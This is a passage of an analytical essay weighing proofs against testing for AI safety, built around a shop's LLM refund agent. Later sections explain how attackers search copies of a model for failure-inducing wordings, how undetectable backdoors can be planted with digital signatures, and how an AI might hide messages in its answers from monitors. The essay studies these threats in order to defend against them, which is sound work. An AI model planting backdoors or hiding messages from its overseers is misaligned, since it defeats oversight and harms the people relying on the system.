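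*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers linked to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts Rice's theorem but rejects the conclusion. The theorem concerns procedures that must work on every program, whereas engineers want to know about one particular program, which they can write so that it is easy to analyse. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

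A checker may also stop without an answer. The shop could refuse to run any program that the checker fails to prove safe. It would then reject some safe programs but never accept an unsafe one, which is consistent with Rice's theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent AI could run arbitrary programs, so guaranteeing its safety would mean guaranteeing the safety of those programs too. CSER answers that engineers could build the AI not to run arbitrary programs, and doubts that solving real problems ever requires it. An agent that writes code and immediately runs it comes close to the case Alfonseca and colleagues had in mind. But the refund agent only needs to look up orders, write replies and request payments, so the shop has no reason to let it run code.

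Rice's theorem is even less of an obstacle for an LLM on its own. The LLM performs a limited number of calculations for each token, and the shop can limit the length of a reply, so the program always stops. In principle, a computer could decide any exact question about the LLM's replies by trying every possible message. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, which is too many for any computer to try. CSER similarly concedes that a program can be predictable in theory and still too complex for anyone to foresee its effects.

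### How bounds grow with the size of the network

Since nobody can try every input, verifiers work with ranges. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x + 3 lies between 3 and 4, so one short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. This method, called *interval arithmetic*, always gives a range that contains every possible output, but the range can be much wider than necessary.

Omohundro's example of the looseness is x − x, where x again lies between 0 and 1. The answer is 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two x's as separate numbers that could each be anywhere from 0 to 1. The lowest possible result is then 0 − 1 and the highest is 1 − 0, so it returns the range from −1 to 1.

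A neural network repeats such steps many times. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple further step such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The following pair of layers leaves out that last step. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer calculates

s = a + b and d = a − b

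and the second calculates

(s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2

which are simply a and b again. Interval arithmetic gives both s and d the range from −2 to 2. It then treats them as unrelated, so it gives both final results the range from −2 to 2 as well, twice the true range. Each further pair of layers doubles the range again. After ten pairs it runs from −1,024 to 1,024, and after twenty it extends more than a million in each direction, although a and b never left the range from −1 to 1.

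Suppose the agent issued a refund whenever the first number exceeded 50. After six pairs of layers, a verifier that relied on these ranges could no longer rule out a refund, even though one could never happen.

Verifiers can reduce the looseness by keeping track of which numbers came from the same source, or by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges and treating each separately. If the verifier splits the range of x into ten pieces, x − x comes out between −0.1 and 0.1 on each. But splitting the ranges of 100 inputs into ten pieces each produces 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Researchers can also train a network so that its ranges stay narrow, though this usually makes it less accurate.

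Such techniques work well on small networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The researchers proved, for example, that one network always advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They also proved that checking such properties for networks of this type is, in general, *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

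Later tools handle much larger networks. In 2022, VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for these tools, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the properties they prove are usually narrow, typically that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture don't change its label. If the shop had such a proof for one customer's photo of a broken vase, it would need another for the next customer's photo.

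For transformers, proofs about behaviour across all inputs have covered only toy tasks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower limits on their accuracy. For four numbers below 64, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The researchers wanted shorter proofs, and found them by working out how the trained network solves the task. The better they understood the network, the closer the proved limit came to its real accuracy. But the network carried out its method only approximately, and the small deviations had no pattern that a short proof could use. The researchers had to assume the worst case for each deviation, and these assumptions added up to a looser limit.

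Dalrymple and colleagues mention a related approach, in which software would automatically analyse a trained network and extract rules that people can read. A verifier could then work on those rules. They regard it as an open question whether this would be easier than writing a good world model.

Hatfield-Dodds's claim in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the weights are intractable is therefore well supported, at least for now. He points out that even an LLM with a few billion parameters, which counts as very small, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Better tools could change that, and AI systems that are good at finding proofs may help build them. But besides handling many more weights, the tools would have to cover every message a customer might write, because the shop cares about all of them, not just slight variations on one.

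### Omohundro and his critics on rounding

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection concerns rounding. A verifier that treats a computer's arithmetic as exact would prove things about a different network from the one in use. The Feynman experiment supports him, because rounding alone changed the text.

He raised the point again in 2024 in the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, a forum post that summarises a discussion between Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber and has the same title as Tegmark's talk. The post proposed a library of popular machine-learning methods with provable bounds on how each behaves. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that no such library would appear with bounds tight enough to matter. One reason he gave was that non-deterministic chips and their many number formats are hard to describe.

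Omohundro declined to bet but replied that non-deterministic hardware isn't generally a problem for proofs. The aim is to bound what a system can do, which doesn't require simulating it exactly. As far as he knew, the number formats all have precise definitions. Some processors guarantee the last digit of certain functions only approximately, which he called an annoyance. A verifier can replace each number with a range that includes every possible rounding and prove that the output never reaches the unsafe region.

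Another commenter objected that those ranges would grow until they were useless in a real LLM, such as the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters stored at low precision. The commenter suspected that calculating tighter ranges wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who could choose the order of every addition might be able to steer the LLM into dangerous behaviour. If so, the LLM wouldn't be safe for every order, and no method could prove that it was. Anyone who wanted a guarantee would have to assume that rounding errors are random and that nobody is arranging them.

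Omohundro replied that better methods remove this kind of looseness, giving x − x as an example, and he expected AI theorem provers to find much tighter bounds. But he acknowledged that trying to bound the behaviour of transformers might not be fruitful.

Omohundro's argument about rounding is stronger than the commenter's. The later work by Thinking Machines also removes much of the difficulty, because if a server always adds in the same order, the verifier has only one order to consider and an attacker can't choose another. The commenter offered no experiment to support the suspicion about steering. But fixing the order doesn't make a proof about a large LLM practical. The commenter noted that in small networks trained on toy tasks, the ranges grow mainly because the weights carry out their task imperfectly, and that rounding contributes little. Omohundro didn't dispute this part of the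 objection, which still stands.

He proposed avoiding the problem by having the AI model, however complex, write a simpler program for the task, together with a proof that the program meets the safety requirements. An AI that couldn't do so would have "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The commenter thought that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar view in his talk. He would gladly use explicit software wherever it works better, but he doubts that it can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and the risks of those uses would remain.

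For the refund agent, an LLM could easily write a short program that enforces the refund cap and prove it correct, but it could not write a short program that judges from a photo whether a vase broke in the post.

### No formula for a good answer

Even if a verifier could handle an LLM of any size, someone would still have to specify what it should prove. Aircraft engineers could say exactly when the collision-avoidance network should advise a right turn, because its inputs were distances, angles and speeds. The shop's owner would have to say exactly which messages and photos entitle a customer to a refund.

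One exact specification is that a correct agent gives the same answers as the experienced staff on the 5,000 old requests. The obvious way to prove that an agent meets it is to run the agent on all 5,000, with rounding fixed and temperature at 0. That proof would be the test the shop already has, and it wouldn't cover any other requests.

The shop could also define a correct answer as one that a second LLM approves. This definition covers every possible request, and it is exact because the second LLM is also a long calculation. The verifier would then have to analyze two large networks instead of one. If it succeeded, the shop would know that the second LLM approves every answer its agent gives, but the second LLM could still approve a false answer that is well written.

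A more modest property is that the agent should make the same decision when a customer rewords a complaint. For pictures, researchers can define a small change by limiting how much each pixel may differ, but words have no such measure. A programmer could list synonyms and require the same decision whenever a customer swaps one for another. That requirement might be wrong if the list included "chipped" and "broken", because the returns policy may treat the two differently.

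An LLM's output has exact properties, but many are of little use. Hatfield-Dodds mentions that its token probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which is true whatever the weights are. Other properties are useful and concern only the text, for example that no reply promises a refund above €200. Given a list of the phrasings that count as a promise, a few lines of ordinary code could check each reply before the customer sees it, without any proof about the weights. Ammann's approach relies on the same idea, because its verifier checks what an AI model proposes.

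### Heuristic arguments

The commenter who objected to Omohundro's ranges also pointed to a middle way between testing an LLM and proving things about it. A *heuristic argument* is an estimate of how a network behaves, made by reasoning about its weights, without proof that the estimate is right. Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The person making the estimate assumes that quantities are unrelated, and revises the estimate if someone finds a connection.

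In the earlier example of x − x, suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who overlooked that the two numbers are the same would treat them as unrelated and estimate that their difference is 0 on average, typically give or take about 0.4. After learning that they are the same, that person would revise the estimate to exactly 0. Interval arithmetic has no such starting guess and has to allow for the worst case throughout.

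The difference becomes large when many small errors add up. Suppose an LLM's calculation includes 10,000 rounding errors, each anywhere between −1 and 1 in some tiny unit. A proof that considers only their sizes has to allow for a total of 10,000. If the errors are independent, the total is typically about 58, because most of them cancel out. The commenter thought any guarantee about a real LLM would need to assume this independence.

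This kind of method could help the shop with very rare failures. A good estimate from the weights might need far fewer clean requests than the 3 million that testing would take, or none.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate how often a transformer with up to four layers would produce a particular rare token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One group of methods, the closer to a heuristic argument, fitted a probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and extended it to the rare case. The other group, a more efficient form of testing, searched for inputs that trigger the token and then corrected for having searched. Both groups gave better estimates than running the network on random inputs, and the search methods gave the best.

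Progress on understanding whole networks has also been slow. In 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, and challenged other researchers to estimate each network's accuracy from its structure more efficiently than by running it on samples. Even a very small LLM has more than a million times as many parameters.

Heuristic arguments avoid the looseness of interval bounds, but they still need a specification. Wu and Hilton had to describe both the inputs and the unwanted token exactly, and the shop has no such description of its customers or of a wrongful refund. A heuristic estimate also has no guaranteed limit on its error. If the presumption of independence fails for a few odd phrasings that all push the LLM towards approval, the estimate will be too low for those messages.

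## The objection that a proof covers only a description of the world

A proof of the refund cap doesn't depend on the LLM's weights. Critics have an objection that applies even to this easy case. It has three premises:

1. A proof is about a formal description, here the shop's four assumptions and the code of its payment function.
2. Harm happens in the world, when money leaves the shop's bank account.
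3. Only evidence can show that the description matches the world.

They conclude that a proof can't replace evidence.

The second premise matters even for pure software, because software runs on physical machines. In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. A program that reads memory in certain patterns can change bits in neighbouring rows of the chip. The proof of the cap assumes that the memory keeps the number the payment function stores. Changing a single bit can turn 200 into 456, so an attacker who managed this on the shop's server might get a €456 refund even though the payment function's proof is valid.

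Omohundro thinks a full solution will need a formal model of the chip's physics. With such a model, engineers might prove that the memory keeps its contents, but they would still have to show that the model matches the chips the factory delivered. They can keep replacing assumptions with proofs from more detailed descriptions, but the most detailed description will itself remain unproven.

The argument is correct, but it doesn't imply that a proof is useless or that the shop needs as much evidence with a proof as without one.

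### The disputes of 1979 and 1988

Computer scientists had this argument long before they tried to verify AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs would never play the role in software engineering that they play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result in their own work. Few people would read the long, tedious proof of an ordinary program with such care. Real programs also change too often, and their specifications are too complex, for proofs to play that role. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also feared what they called the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe a program can't fail leave out provisions for failure, so that when it does fail, it fails massively.

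De Millo and colleagues opened an earlier version of the paper with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He asked how someone who offers a precise definition that is supposed to match Rosser's vague intuition intends to show that the two are the same. They can't prove it, because a proof would need a precise version of the intuition.

The paper pleased some practitioners. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* that it had explained to him why he shouldn't look for formal proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in a note on his own *Letter to the Editor*, credits the paper with excellent observations but thinks it reached some wrong conclusions. He complains that it presented the debate as one between reasonable engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts with unrealistic hopes for it, although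 he admits there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

Omohundro blames the paper for setting computer science back by decades, in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. That seems to overstate its influence. Even in 2009, the seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, so most companies would probably have done without proofs even if the paper had never been published.

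Part of the 1979 argument is out of date, because a computer can now check a proof that nobody would want to read. But people still have to read the specification. In its programme thesis of May 2026, ARIA expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. In the first version of the refund cap, for example, the gap that allowed five refunds for one television was in the specification.

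The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988), arguing that no proof could guarantee how a program would perform. He distinguished an algorithm, a logical structure that people can prove things about, from a program running on a physical machine, whose behavior is an empirical question. The paper drew angry letters, including *Editorial Process Verification*, which objected that Fetzer had wrongly described the goal of verification as an absolute guarantee.

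In *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) recalls that Fetzer declared verification impossible and wanted the US government to stop funding it. Ladkin's refutation is that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification requires nothing, one step of logic proves that the program meets it. This is correct, even for a program running on real hardware, but only because nothing can violate such a specification. Once the specification forbids something, such as a payment above €200, whether the hardware will behave as required is an empirical question again.

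Fetzer later wrote that he had consistently accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so he and his critics agreed on more than the letters suggest. Both accepted that people can prove things about a program as a mathematical object, and the critics denied ever promising an absolute guarantee of anything beyond that. Much of the quarrel was about what the advocates had promised, as is much of the current quarrel over "guaranteed safe AI".

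### Whether the problem has only moved

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds tells advocates of world models and safety specifications that they haven't solved the problem, "you've just moved it around a bit". A commenter under *Provably Safe AI* also thinks that a proof moves the discussion, to whether the proof is correct and whether it proves the right thing, but considers both steps in the right direction. Which of them is right depends on whether evidence is easier to get for the new questions than for the original one.

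To claim from tests alone that the agent breaks the €200 cap on fewer than one request in a million, the shop would need about 3 million clean requests, and would have to start again whenever the hosting company replaced the LLM. With the proof, it needs evidence for its four assumptions instead:

- The LLM may output any text. This is true of every LLM, so it needs no testing.
- Every refund goes through the payment function. A programmer can check which other programs have the password for the payment provider.
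- The provider carries out each instruction once, for the stated amount. This does need a long record, and the same arithmetic applies. But a large provider may handle 3 million payments a day for all its customers, and a new LLM at the shop doesn't affect that record.
- Only an employee can create an approval. A thief could steal an employee's password, and a long period without thefts is weak evidence about what a determined thief could do.

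Evidence is much easier to get for three of the four assumptions, but it is still hard to get for the fourth. The shop still has to justify the assumptions, but it is better off than it was without the proof. It would be worse off if the proof had required a model of its customers' honesty.

Ammann also argues, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that in hers they are at least written down where other people can check them. This is an advantage over a test record, whose assumptions often go unstated. But a written list can also give false confidence, because it includes only the assumptions somebody thought of.

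### Dickson's five limitations

Dickson turns the general objection into five predictions about AI. The first is that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that the landing software wouldn't fail through its own bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would therefore reduce a 50% chance of failure only to about 40%.

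Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being precise, as with the wide range for the dollar's value. She also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber hitting the ball was the hardest thing to simulate, and the engineers did it well enough by modelling three extra springs. She concedes that nobody has a certified limit on the error of those springs. The robot therefore shows that a simple model can be useful, which Dickson doesn't deny, but its model doesn't provably include everything the rubber might do.

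Ammann thinks that guarantees over short periods could help a lot. One design combines an advanced controller with a simpler, safer backup. The verifier only has to show, a step or two ahead, that the backup could still take over safely. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always behave well.

The shop could use this design to limit refunds made without human approval to €100,000 a day. The agent is the advanced controller, and the backup puts every refund in a queue for staff. Before each payment, a few lines of code check whether two more refunds of €200 could take the day's total past €100,000. Once the total exceeds €99,600, all further refunds go into the queue. The shop can easily prove that this works, without predicting any requests, because the queue is safe at any moment. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers would have to prove that the backup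 can land it from wherever the switch happens, which requires a model of flight.

Dickson also argues that even a good model is useless without detailed data about the starting conditions. Mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so nobody will soon have enough to simulate a whole person. Ammann answers that complete data are necessary only for precise predictions. The refund cap supports her answer, since the shop can prove it without knowing anything about the customer's brain. Her answer doesn't help when the only safe limit that can be proved from incomplete data is too wide to be useful.

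Dickson also predicts that most of the AI threats people worry about are too complex to model. He mentions chatbots that spread misinformation, where the harm depends on who repeats the reply and to whom. Ammann largely agrees with him about chatbots but disagrees about his other main example, DNA synthesis.

Dickson accepts that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but he expects it to transform modelling and specification only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expects ordinary AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find odd cases that expose gaps in it. She wants people to check the results, because an AI that wrote the model unsupervised could introduce mistakes or deliberate deceptions.

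Some evidence from 2025 fits Dickson's distinction between proving and specifying. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), a newsletter, summarises several benchmarks. In one, LLMs received a formal specification and had to write code that provably met it, which they did in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean. In another, they had to derive the specification from a description in ordinary language and then write the code and the proof, and even o3-mini passed less than 4% of the time. Many answers failed to compile, so specification wasn't the only difficulty, and newer models would surely do better. A third group of researchers found it hard even to judge whether a specification is good, so Rosser's question is still open in practice. The usual method is to compare the specification with one that an expert wrote by hand, which has limited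 such benchmarks to a few hundred simple problems.

Dickson looks too pessimistic about timing, at least for software. In a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities his programme had planned to pay for would be developed anyway. This is weaker evidence about models of human biology, because the missing knowledge there has to come from laboratories.

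Dickson's last limitation is that a buyer can check that a proof is valid, but can't easily check that a particular machine matches the proof's description and has no hidden back doors or manufacturing defects. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems will always need intensive, continuous inspection. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication. A chip in the shop's server could compute a fingerprint of the running code and sign it with a key that never leaves the chip. The payment provider would then accept instructions only if the fingerprint matched that of the proved code.

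This replaces inspecting the whole server with trusting one chip, and Ammann accepts that somebody still has to make sure nobody has tampered with the chip. The wider problem is giving outsiders good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not some other system. ARIA's thesis lists this problem as unsolved, and existing methods from cryptography and supply-chain security need further work before they can solve it. Authentication could greatly reduce the amount of inspection needed, but Dickson is right that some will still be necessary.

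### Whether monitoring makes sense beside a guarantee

Several of Ammann's replies rely on a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks whether what happens is within what the world model allows. If it isn't, the system switches to a more cautious mode. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that he strongly supports monitoring, but that monitoring would make no sense for anyone who really believed in the guarantee.

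The shop has proved that no unapproved refund exceeds €200 if the four assumptions hold. His reply would be right about an unconditional guarantee, but this one depends on assumptions that software can monitor. For example, a program could compare the provider's statement with the payment function's log every night. A payment that appears only in the statement would reveal that some other program can reach the account, which checking the proof would not reveal.

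Suppose again that on any day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of the assumptions fails. If nobody checks, a failed assumption stays failed, and the shop spends an average of about 59 days of the first year relying on a false assumption. If the nightly comparison catches every failure and staff repair it by morning, the average falls to about a third of a day. The comparison shortens each failure, but the chance of at least one during the year is 31% either way.

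Hatfield-Dodds's case is stronger where even one failure is unacceptable. The nightly comparison finds a stray payment of €50,000 only after the money has gone. A shop may survive that loss, but a laboratory that discovers overnight that its machine made a dangerous virus may not be able to undo the harm. For such uses, the assumptions have to hold the first time, so they need strong evidence in advance. A monitor's records are also operational evidence, so an advocate who relies on a monitor has accepted the critics' third premise.

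### DNA synthesis

The two sides disagree most about machines that make DNA from a sequence the user types in. Someone could use such a machine to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that these machines should come with proofs of safety, and people have interpreted the proposal in very different ways.

Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, took the requirement to mean that the machine must prove its DNA safe for humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson argued that an exact prediction would require simulating a virus inside a whole body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and one of the most advanced simulations he could find, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple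 cell.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. They assume that someone, such as a biosafety board, draws up a *whitelist* of allowed sequences. The machine refuses all other sequences, and the proof has to show that nobody, including a hostile AI, can make it accept one. But Dickson's broader reading had some basis, because Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, suggested proving for a particular sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit.

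Ammann defends a version between these two. She argues that we can show that a virus can't infect humans without simulating a body, by checking every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. Each check involves a patch of cell surface only 100 nanometres in radius.

| What the proof would show | What people must find out first | What the machine would refuse unnecessarily |
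|---|---|---|
| This DNA is harmless to humans | How any sequence affects a human body over years | Little, if the knowledge were complete |
| This virus can't enter a human cell | How each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells | Some useful gene therapies |
| This sequence is on the approved list | Which sequences are safe enough to approve | Every harmless sequence that the board hasn't approved yet |

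Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson are right that the first version is out of reach. Ammann admits that her version is also too hard for current methods. It would also leave gaps, because it covers only viruses. Some snake venoms contain proteins that paralyse muscles from outside the cell, and a machine that checked only for entry into cells could make the DNA for one of these proteins.

The proof for the whitelist needs no biology. A short program compares two strings of letters, and engineers could prove it correct today. The board would have to draw up the list from biological evidence and judgement, considering, for example, whether a user could order two approved pieces and join them into something the board would have refused. The machine also has to resist someone who opens the case and bypasses the comparison. Omohundro and Tegmark propose hardware that senses tampering and erases its cryptographic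 keys, so engineers would need a model of physical attacks for this part.

A strict whitelist would also obstruct research. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds asked advocates to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work. A whitelist can't do this, because new research often needs new sequences. It would work much better for a factory that makes the same few products every week.

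### A wager on an unpickable lock

Omohundro and Goldhaber's list of useful projects in *Provably Safe AI* includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and in 2024 offered to bet that nobody would manage it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a lock design with a formal proof that covers mechanical picking, and at least three locks matching it exist. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and would-be pickers may study it beforehand. If such locks exist, Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick them by the end of 2027 and failed, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if nobody makes a credible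 attempt, each man gives half his stake to charity. A member of the LessWrong team agreed to settle disputes.

At these odds, Goldhaber needs about a 9% chance of winning to break even. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. As of July 2026, there was still no verified lock or settlement in the discussion.

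If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, the result will be better evidence of how much interest and money the idea attracted than of whether a proof can hold for a metal object. A verified lock that an expert then picked would be much more informative, because it would show which assumption was false. Goldhaber can't win with a proof alone, because experts have to try the lock and fail. Both men therefore accepted that the proof's value depends partly on testing.

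Commenters were arguing about what the proof should cover before anyone had designed anything. One asked whether a pick could be an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts. Another suggested excluding a robot arm that takes the key out of its owner's pocket. A third replied that every specification has gaps nobody anticipated, and that defining "picking" well is a large part of the task.

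Omohundro responded by proposing a different lock design. In ordinary locks, the part that senses the key's shape also checks it, so a picker can feel when a guess is partly right. He would separate the two functions, so that nothing a picker can reach reveals anything about the correct key. The designers then wouldn't need a list of tools, because no tool could extract information through the keyhole. They would still have to show that the metal parts don't leak information in some other way, perhaps through sound.

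### What advocates concede

The examples so far suggest where proofs about physical systems are most likely to succeed, and Ammann reaches a similar conclusion. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends her approach for systems that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless there are so many of them that their differences average out. She concedes that open-ended chatbots are a poor fit.

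She intends the approach to contain AI systems that are too dangerous for current tests and training methods to make safe. She excludes systems that could discover new physical principles on their own, because they might act through effects that no world model includes. She also doesn't intend the approach to give an AI good goals.

One of her proposals shows why conversation is difficult. To stop a very capable AI from hiding messages in its answers, she would require a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and giving none, which is a single bit of information. A reply to a customer with a broken vase can't pass this test, because there are many acceptable ways to apologise. If there were 1,000, the agent's choice among them could carry about ten bits.

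Hatfield-Dodds finds these concessions frustrating. He complains that when advocates discuss feasibility, they talk about closed, well-understood domains that exclude ordinary language, but when they argue that the work is important, they say that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He acknowledges that different people often make the two claims. The complaint is fair to the movement as a whole, since Tegmark would ban AGI without quantitative safety bounds and Ammann doesn't expect to provide them for a chatbot. She makes a narrower case for the work's importance, arguing that verified software and hardware could protect power grids, water supplies and other infrastructure from attacks, including attacks by AI. That would reduce the damage an unsafe AI could do without making the AI itself safe.

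Other advocates have lowered their claims further. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a LessWrong post of October 2025, distinguishes the gap between a program and its specification, which a proof closes, from the gap between the specification and what should happen in the world, which a proof leaves open. For example, an attacker can still use a *side channel*, such as the time a program takes to answer, if the specification doesn't mention it. The post therefore presents proof as one layer of protection among several, with the other layers covering its weaknesses, and rejects writing human values into a specification and proving that an AI satisfies it.

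The same author publishes *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, which was called "Progress in GSAI" (guaranteed safe AI) until late 2025. The name changed partly because the word "guarantee" doesn't suggest the Swiss cheese model, in which safety comes from several imperfect layers of defence. According to the October post, Omohundro would rather try to close the second gap than fully accept this layered approach.

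### How ARIA changed its programme

Britain's largest investment in these ideas, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, has also moved towards software. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a small conventional program that checks each action an AI model proposes before it takes effect.

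In November 2025 Dalrymple announced that the programme would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. He told ARIA that he would probably have rejected every applicant, because general AI models were improving so fast. The £18 million for the team went into tools for modelling and proof. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, water systems and air traffic control.

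The programme then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA says this was because AI had advanced faster than it projected, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The May 2026 thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims first to make society more resilient.

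Dickson predicted that proofs would do better with code than with the physical world, and the programme has moved in that direction. This only weakly supports the prediction, because ARIA cancelled the second round for other reasons, before anyone knew whether the physical models would work. The first round of physical projects continues, and one of them shows how much evidence a world model needs. A team trying to improve the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of its work on mathematical models of the supply chain.

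ARIA still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals. For now, it cites an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. ARIA's own funding call, which closed on 1 July 2026, had one track for building and verifying security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation.

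## The objection that test evidence fails against rare harm and adversaries

Advocates of proof, in turn, argue that tests and monitored use can't justify relying on AI systems that could do great harm, however carefully people collect the evidence. Much of this argument comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, and events at OpenAI between May and October 2026 show how it applies in practice.

### Attackers who search for failures

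A measured failure rate applies to requests from people who aren't trying to make the agent fail, but an attacker looks for failures. Suppose one wording in a million makes the refund agent pay whoever uses it. A test on 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of including such a wording. A fraudster who builds a rough copy of the agent with the same LLM could try a million wordings without contacting the shop, and would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works on the copy. If that wording also works on the real agent, the fraudster can use it on every order.

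Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated in great detail for several months. Users still found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Testers can also search for weaknesses by *red-teaming*, in which people or AI agents attack a system on its owner's behalf. Suppose a red team attacks the refund agent for 100 hours without success, and on the first day after release 1,000 people each try for an hour. If they are as skilled as the red team and don't repeat each other's attempts, Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior opinion gives only a 9% chance that all of them fail. Red-teaming is therefore good evidence only if the defenders search about as hard as the attackers will. A shop can manage that, because few people will spend weeks on a €200 refund, but it is much harder for a system that a foreign intelligence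 service wants to break into.

### Backdoors that no test can find

In the extreme case, searching doesn't help. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how a dishonest company could train a model with a hidden *backdoor*, a secret way to control its output.

One of their methods uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check to the model for a valid signature in the fine detail of each input. If there is one, the model changes its answer. Otherwise it works normally. For the shop, the signature might be in the faint noise of a customer's photo, and the company could sell signed photos to fraudsters.

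A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, and cryptographers believe that no computer can do this in a reasonable time. The model would therefore pass 3 billion tests as easily as 3,000. An inspector might still notice the signature check in the program. But for some simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and training data, again under cryptographic assumptions.

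The result requires a dishonest trainer, so it is no evidence about how often honest training leaves dangerous flaws by accident. It is also as much a problem for proofs about weights as it is for tests. Suppose a fast method, using only the weights and the training data, could certify honest networks of these types as free of backdoors and never certified a network that had one. It could then distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which Goldwasser and colleagues showed to be infeasible. The proof of the refund cap isn't affected, because it allows for an LLM that outputs anything. Undetectable backdoors are therefore a reason to check what a model does, for example with a gatekeeper, rather than to try to prove that the model is harmless.

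### Harms that allow no second attempt

Hoare's engineers made software reliable partly by correcting errors that customers had run into. This works only for errors that people can survive. The shop can learn from ten wrongful refunds a day, but it would be too dangerous to wait for pandemics to find out how often an AI system helps to start one.

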